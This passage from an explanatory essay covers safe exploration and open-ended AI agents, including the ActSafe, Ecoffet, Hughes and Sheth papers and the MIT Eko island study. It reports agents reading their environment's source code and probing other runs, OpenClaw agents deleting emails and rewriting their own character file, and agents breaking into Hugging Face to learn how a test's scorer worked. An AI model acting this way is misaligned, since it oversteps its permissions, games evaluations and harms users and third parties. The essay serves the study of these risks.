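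Yarden As and colleagues tested a version of this. Their ActSafe agent explored a simulated environment for 300,000 steps, then they changed the motor gearing or the floor friction. Without the uncertainty penalty and the optimizer that helps enforce its budget, the agent did not always stay within that budget after the change. With both in place, it adapted safely, though the caution sometimes lowered its task reward. The changed environment was also a simulation, so the test covers only the kinds of difference the researchers thought to introduce.

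Ray and colleagues expect more training to move into the real world, because people and complex systems are hard to simulate. A person could approve each risky action, but an agent may explore too often or too fast for anyone to keep up. The agent would then have to judge for itself which actions need approval, and find something safe to do while it waits.

Self-driving cars already learn partly from public roads, as their makers advertise. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examines two accidents in which investigators blamed missing safety measures as well as technical failures. In one case, the US National Transportation Safety Board officially attributed the accident to the company's "inadequate safety culture". A human supervisor is a safe fallback, like SOOPER's reserve policy, but the guarantee no longer holds if the supervisor isn't paying attention.

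## 2020 to 2026: agents that choose what to explore, and what went wrong

ActSafe and SOOPER explore within a task and a cost budget that people have set. An open-ended system keeps setting itself new goals. It might build a tower, then see how far it can throw a block, then draw a pattern on the ground. Such a system is harder to keep safe because designers can't easily write a cost function for activities they haven't thought of.

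### Control and creativity

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. It compares two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In the first, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the second, a central agency decides what they study and restricts what they share. The second would probably make much less progress, but the first might publish a better way to make biological weapons.

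A designer influences an open-ended system only indirectly, and Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which intentions and results can separate:

- **Ideal objective.** What the designer really wants, such as a robot that can help in any home.
- **Explicit incentives.** What the search actually rewards, such as new behaviour.
- **Agent incentives.** What the resulting agent pursues, such as emptying every cupboard it hasn't seen before.

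Their main example is biological evolution. The explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, but evolution produced humans with other incentives, such as hunger. Hunger helped people survive when food was scarce but now contributes to obesity where food is plentiful.

Ecoffet and colleagues don't regard every such gap as a failure. They think nearly everything of moral worth came from people's freedom to question their desires and pursue justice or art instead of having as many children as possible. Much AI safety research, by contrast, tries to keep an agent's incentives aligned with its designer's. The human example gives only weak grounds for optimism about AI, because it is a single case and humans are judging it by human values.

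Attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose measuring how predictable open-ended systems are. A researcher could run a system for a while, copy it, let the copies continue with different random numbers, and measure how far they diverge. In another proposed test, a system must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Ecoffet and colleagues say they have few confident recommendations for making such systems safe.

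### The case that advanced AI needs open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness by what an observer can learn from a system's products. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended if it meets two conditions:

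novel: for any t and any T > t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

learnable: for any t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Some invented errors for a system that designs aircraft show both.

| Designs seen so far | Error on design 40 | Error on design 50 | Error on design 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The errors rise along each row, so the system keeps producing designs that are harder to predict. They decrease down each column, so studying earlier designs helps the observer predict later ones. A television showing static fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned that every picture is equally likely, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. A television that someone keeps switching to arbitrary new kinds of noise fails the second, because earlier channels don't help the observer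 predict the next.

A system can meet this definition without setting its own goals. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as open-ended for human players, even though its goal was always to win. They describe agents that choose their own goals as one of several ways to build more general open-ended systems.

Their argument that superhuman AI needs this property goes roughly as follows:

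1. A superhuman AI would, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. Humans gain knowledge and technology through open-ended discovery, so the AI would have to be capable of it too.
3. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't provide endless novelty, because an observer who had learned the dataset could eventually predict what the model produces.
4. The AI would therefore have to gather new data by forming hypotheses, testing them and building on the results, as scientists do.

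They think language models make this practical because training on human writing has given them a sense of what people find interesting.

The first two steps make the conclusion partly a matter of definition. The fourth step is a prediction about efficiency, because Hughes and colleagues accept that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle but doubt that anyone could collect it in advance. The argument also doesn't show that the AI must choose or run the experiments alone. People could choose and run them, as they would have to with LawZero's proposed system.

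Hughes and colleagues also see open-ended search as an aggressive form of exploration, and suggest adapting safe-exploration methods to it. By their definition, a system is no longer open-ended for human observers once what it produces becomes too complex for people to learn from. They therefore treat human understanding as necessary for a system to be useful as well as safe.

### Seven hazards and the proposed safeguards

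*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition but reaches a more cautious conclusion. If later products are always less predictable, a safety test covers less and less of what the system does. Suppose testers accept an expected harm of up to 0.01 per product. The hundredth product may pass with 0.002, while the ten-thousandth, which nobody could have anticipated, has 0.05.

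They name seven hazards and suggest research on safeguards.

| Hazard | How it arises | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | New products differ more and more from those people have checked | Keep exploration close to behaviour known to be safe |
| Loss of control | Guidance becomes outdated as the system and its surroundings change | Update the guidance, and keep some rules that always apply |
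| Misalignment | The system's values drift, or safe parts interact harmfully | Repeat safety training and testing throughout the system's life |
| Poor traceability | Small early differences grow, so nobody can reproduce a result | Require readable reasoning, and limit how fast complexity grows |
| Wasted resources | A long search may find nothing useful | Set resource limits that adapt during the search |
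| Harm to society | Inventions arrive faster than institutions can respond, and responsibility is unclear | Require audits and consult the public |
| Conflict between speed, novelty and safety | Improving two makes the third worse | Choose the balance openly for each use |

People can't check everything such a system produces, so Sheth and colleagues also suggest using low-compute automated monitors to screen all of it and pass doubtful cases to more capable supervisors. For high-stakes uses, they suggest keeping the system in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or limiting what it can do in the real world.

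They say that speed, novelty and safety unavoidably conflict, but don't prove it. ActSafe was both safer and faster than OPAX on one task, but partly because it left unsafe states unexplored. This fits their claim that an agent can't maximize all three.

The 2026 version of the paper cites reported incidents with OpenClaw, software for running AI agents. In one, an agent was told to ask for confirmation before acting, but the software lost that instruction when the agent's working memory filled up and the earlier text was condensed. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file describing its character, and nobody noticed the change in behaviour for two weeks. These reports are second-hand, and the first agent was pursuing a task rather than seeking novelty. They support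 the concern about long unsupervised runs better than the claim that novelty itself is dangerous.

Sheth and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves. The researchers reply that coordination can also amplify failures. The second is that open-ended methods can find weaknesses in models, much as novelty-trained language models do in red-teaming. The researchers agree, but say the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. The third is that limits may be ineffective or block valuable discoveries. The researchers reply that they want early safety analysis, not broad restrictions on research.

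### Thirteen agents on an island

In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT tested what capable agents do when nobody gives them a task. They put 13 separate copies of an agent called Eko on identical simulated islands for 30 hours each. Eko runs on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a programming assistant. It receives the positions of objects as text and can walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw things.

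Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a ring and a rock that produced extra cubes if it hit something hard enough. Every hour, the program reset the island and the agent's conversation but kept the agent's notes. If the agent stopped, an automatic message prompted it to continue doing whatever it wanted. The agent received no reward, and its model's weights never changed, so anything it learned had to be in its notes and other saved files.

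The agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out pictures and ran experiments. One mounted the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. Another chose a figure it hadn't drawn before and drew it on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions.

An agent that sets its own goals also has to judge whether it has reached them. One agent wrote a program for juggling two blocks, which counted 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent realised it had been grabbing the blocks again just after letting go. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. It had already built a monument to an earlier run of ten cycles, most of which probably had the same flaw.

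### What the agents learned

Cloos and colleagues then gave the agents four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 fresh copies that had no notes about the island. The Spire is the island's highest point.

| Measure | After 30 hours on the island | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
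| Agents that failed to throw a block onto the Spire | 3 of 13 | More than half |
| Height of the tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The agents had learned useful things without knowing what the tests would be. But the comparison was with no experience, so it doesn't show whether 30 hours of free exploration is better than 30 hours of assigned practice.

To find out what the notes contributed, the researchers deleted one piece of knowledge from each of three agents' notes. They ran the edited and unedited versions five times on every task.

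- **Making more cubes.** Without its notes on smashing the rock, one agent built two towers on average instead of six. Two is the most that the original twelve cubes allow. Its other scores didn't change.
- **Throwing during a jump.** Without this technique, another agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire. But it placed more objects there in a separate task, probably because it went back to a slower and more reliable method.
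- **A false belief.** The third agent had noted that it should build towers by throwing blocks, not placing them. Deleting this advice significantly raised its score for the tallest tower.

The researchers chose these three agents, so the results show that notes can help or harm, but not how often they do.

Another agent noted that it had "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and advised itself not to waste time on it. It never got onto a raised platform, though other agents repeatedly did. The failure is similar in Kolter and Ng's gamble example, where early bad results stop the agent from making the attempts that would correct its mistaken conclusion. A bonus for neglected actions, like Sutton's, would eventually have made the climbing agent try jumping again.

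### A discovery the designers had not expected

The designers had hidden the trick with the rock for agents to find, but they didn't know that throwing a block during a jump would send it much higher. While writing the island's code, an AI coding assistant had made thrown blocks keep the speed of the jump, which the researchers hadn't asked for. The researchers write in their main account that six agents discovered the technique, but they count seven from the agents' notes.

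One agent tested its explanation by throwing a block while falling. If the block kept the agent's speed, it should rise less than a block thrown from the ground with the same force, and it did. Other explanations were less sound, such as one agent's claim that the ring flew far because of aerodynamics, which the island doesn't simulate.

Finding an unknown rule on a simulated island is harmless, but the agents also explored outside the island. In early runs without a sandbox, some read the source code that defined their world. Some came across other runs and interacted with them, and some inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment. The researchers then isolated every agent from the source code, the other runs and the internet. Cloos and colleagues conclude that agents should play only in monitored environments built for play, and not while driving a car or working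 in a factory.

### Did the prompt make them curious?

The agents had some encouragement to explore, because a file described Eko as a "naturally curious" character that got bored easily and loved exploring. Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without this file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

They also gave the full description to five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6, in other coding assistants. Both groups did far fewer kinds of things than the Claude agents. So the description wasn't clearly necessary for varied exploration, and it wasn't enough to produce it in every system.

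The evidence comes from only five agents, and a language model sorted their activities into a fixed list, which could hide differences. The agents without the character file still received instructions to carry on. Their notes template also had spaces for hypotheses and for the evidence that would confirm or refute them, which may have encouraged experiments.

The cognitive scientist Eunice Yiu, quoted in UNN's news report *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, doubted that the paper establishes real play and wanted more evidence about the cognitive functions behind the behaviour. Cloos and colleagues claim only that the behaviour has the outward signs of play, and don't explain how the model came to behave this way. Cloos says in ČT24's Czech news report *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti* that such agents explore when allowed to and follow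 instructions precisely when they get them. The early runs suggest that the sandbox's limits matter as well as the instructions.

### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates advanced AI, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The case also supports Sheth and colleagues' reply about cooperation, because these agents coordinated to do harm.

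Also in August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8 per cent). The reason for these actions can't be determined from the count alone.

### Three reasons to seek information

An agent that investigates something it was never asked about may look curious, but the cause could be any of three things.

| Source | What drives the search | When it should stop | What would reduce it |
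|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in bonus | Reward for new or informative experience | When the bonus fades | Lowering or removing the bonus in training |
| Prompted persona | Instructions that describe a curious character | When the instructions change | Rewriting the prompt |
| Means to a goal | Information that helps with the task | When knowing more no longer helps | Changing the task's incentives, or blocking access |

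An agent can have a strong reason to investigate even if its curiosity bonus is zero. Suppose passing a test is worth 1, and the agent has a 50 per cent chance of passing if it guesses what the scorer checks. If it finds out, its chance rises to 90 per cent, and finding out costs 0.1 in time and effort:

value of guessing = 0.5

value of investigating first = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

The agent does better to investigate. If the reward includes no penalty for breaking into another company's computers, that harm doesn't enter the calculation.

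METR's judgement about the Hugging Face attack fits this third source, since knowing how a scorer works can help an agent score well. But this is a judgement about motives, and an agent's explanation of its conduct may not give the real cause. Telling similar agents how the scorer works before they start would test this more directly. Agents that wanted the information only for the score should then stop looking for it, while agents with a lasting curiosity bonus would explore something else unfamiliar.

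Neither METR nor AISI is known to have attributed the conduct to an intrinsic reward. The models' training may still have included one, and a model trained with one could keep exploring after training ends. Eko's exploration is also hard to trace to one source. Eko had no reward on the island, and removing the persona made no clear difference, so the tendency to explore may come from the model's earlier training, which the experiment didn't examine.

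This distinction affects which safeguard to use. EIPO, for example, could keep a curiosity bonus from reducing an agent's task reward, but it would not stop an agent from breaking into a computer to get information that raises its score.
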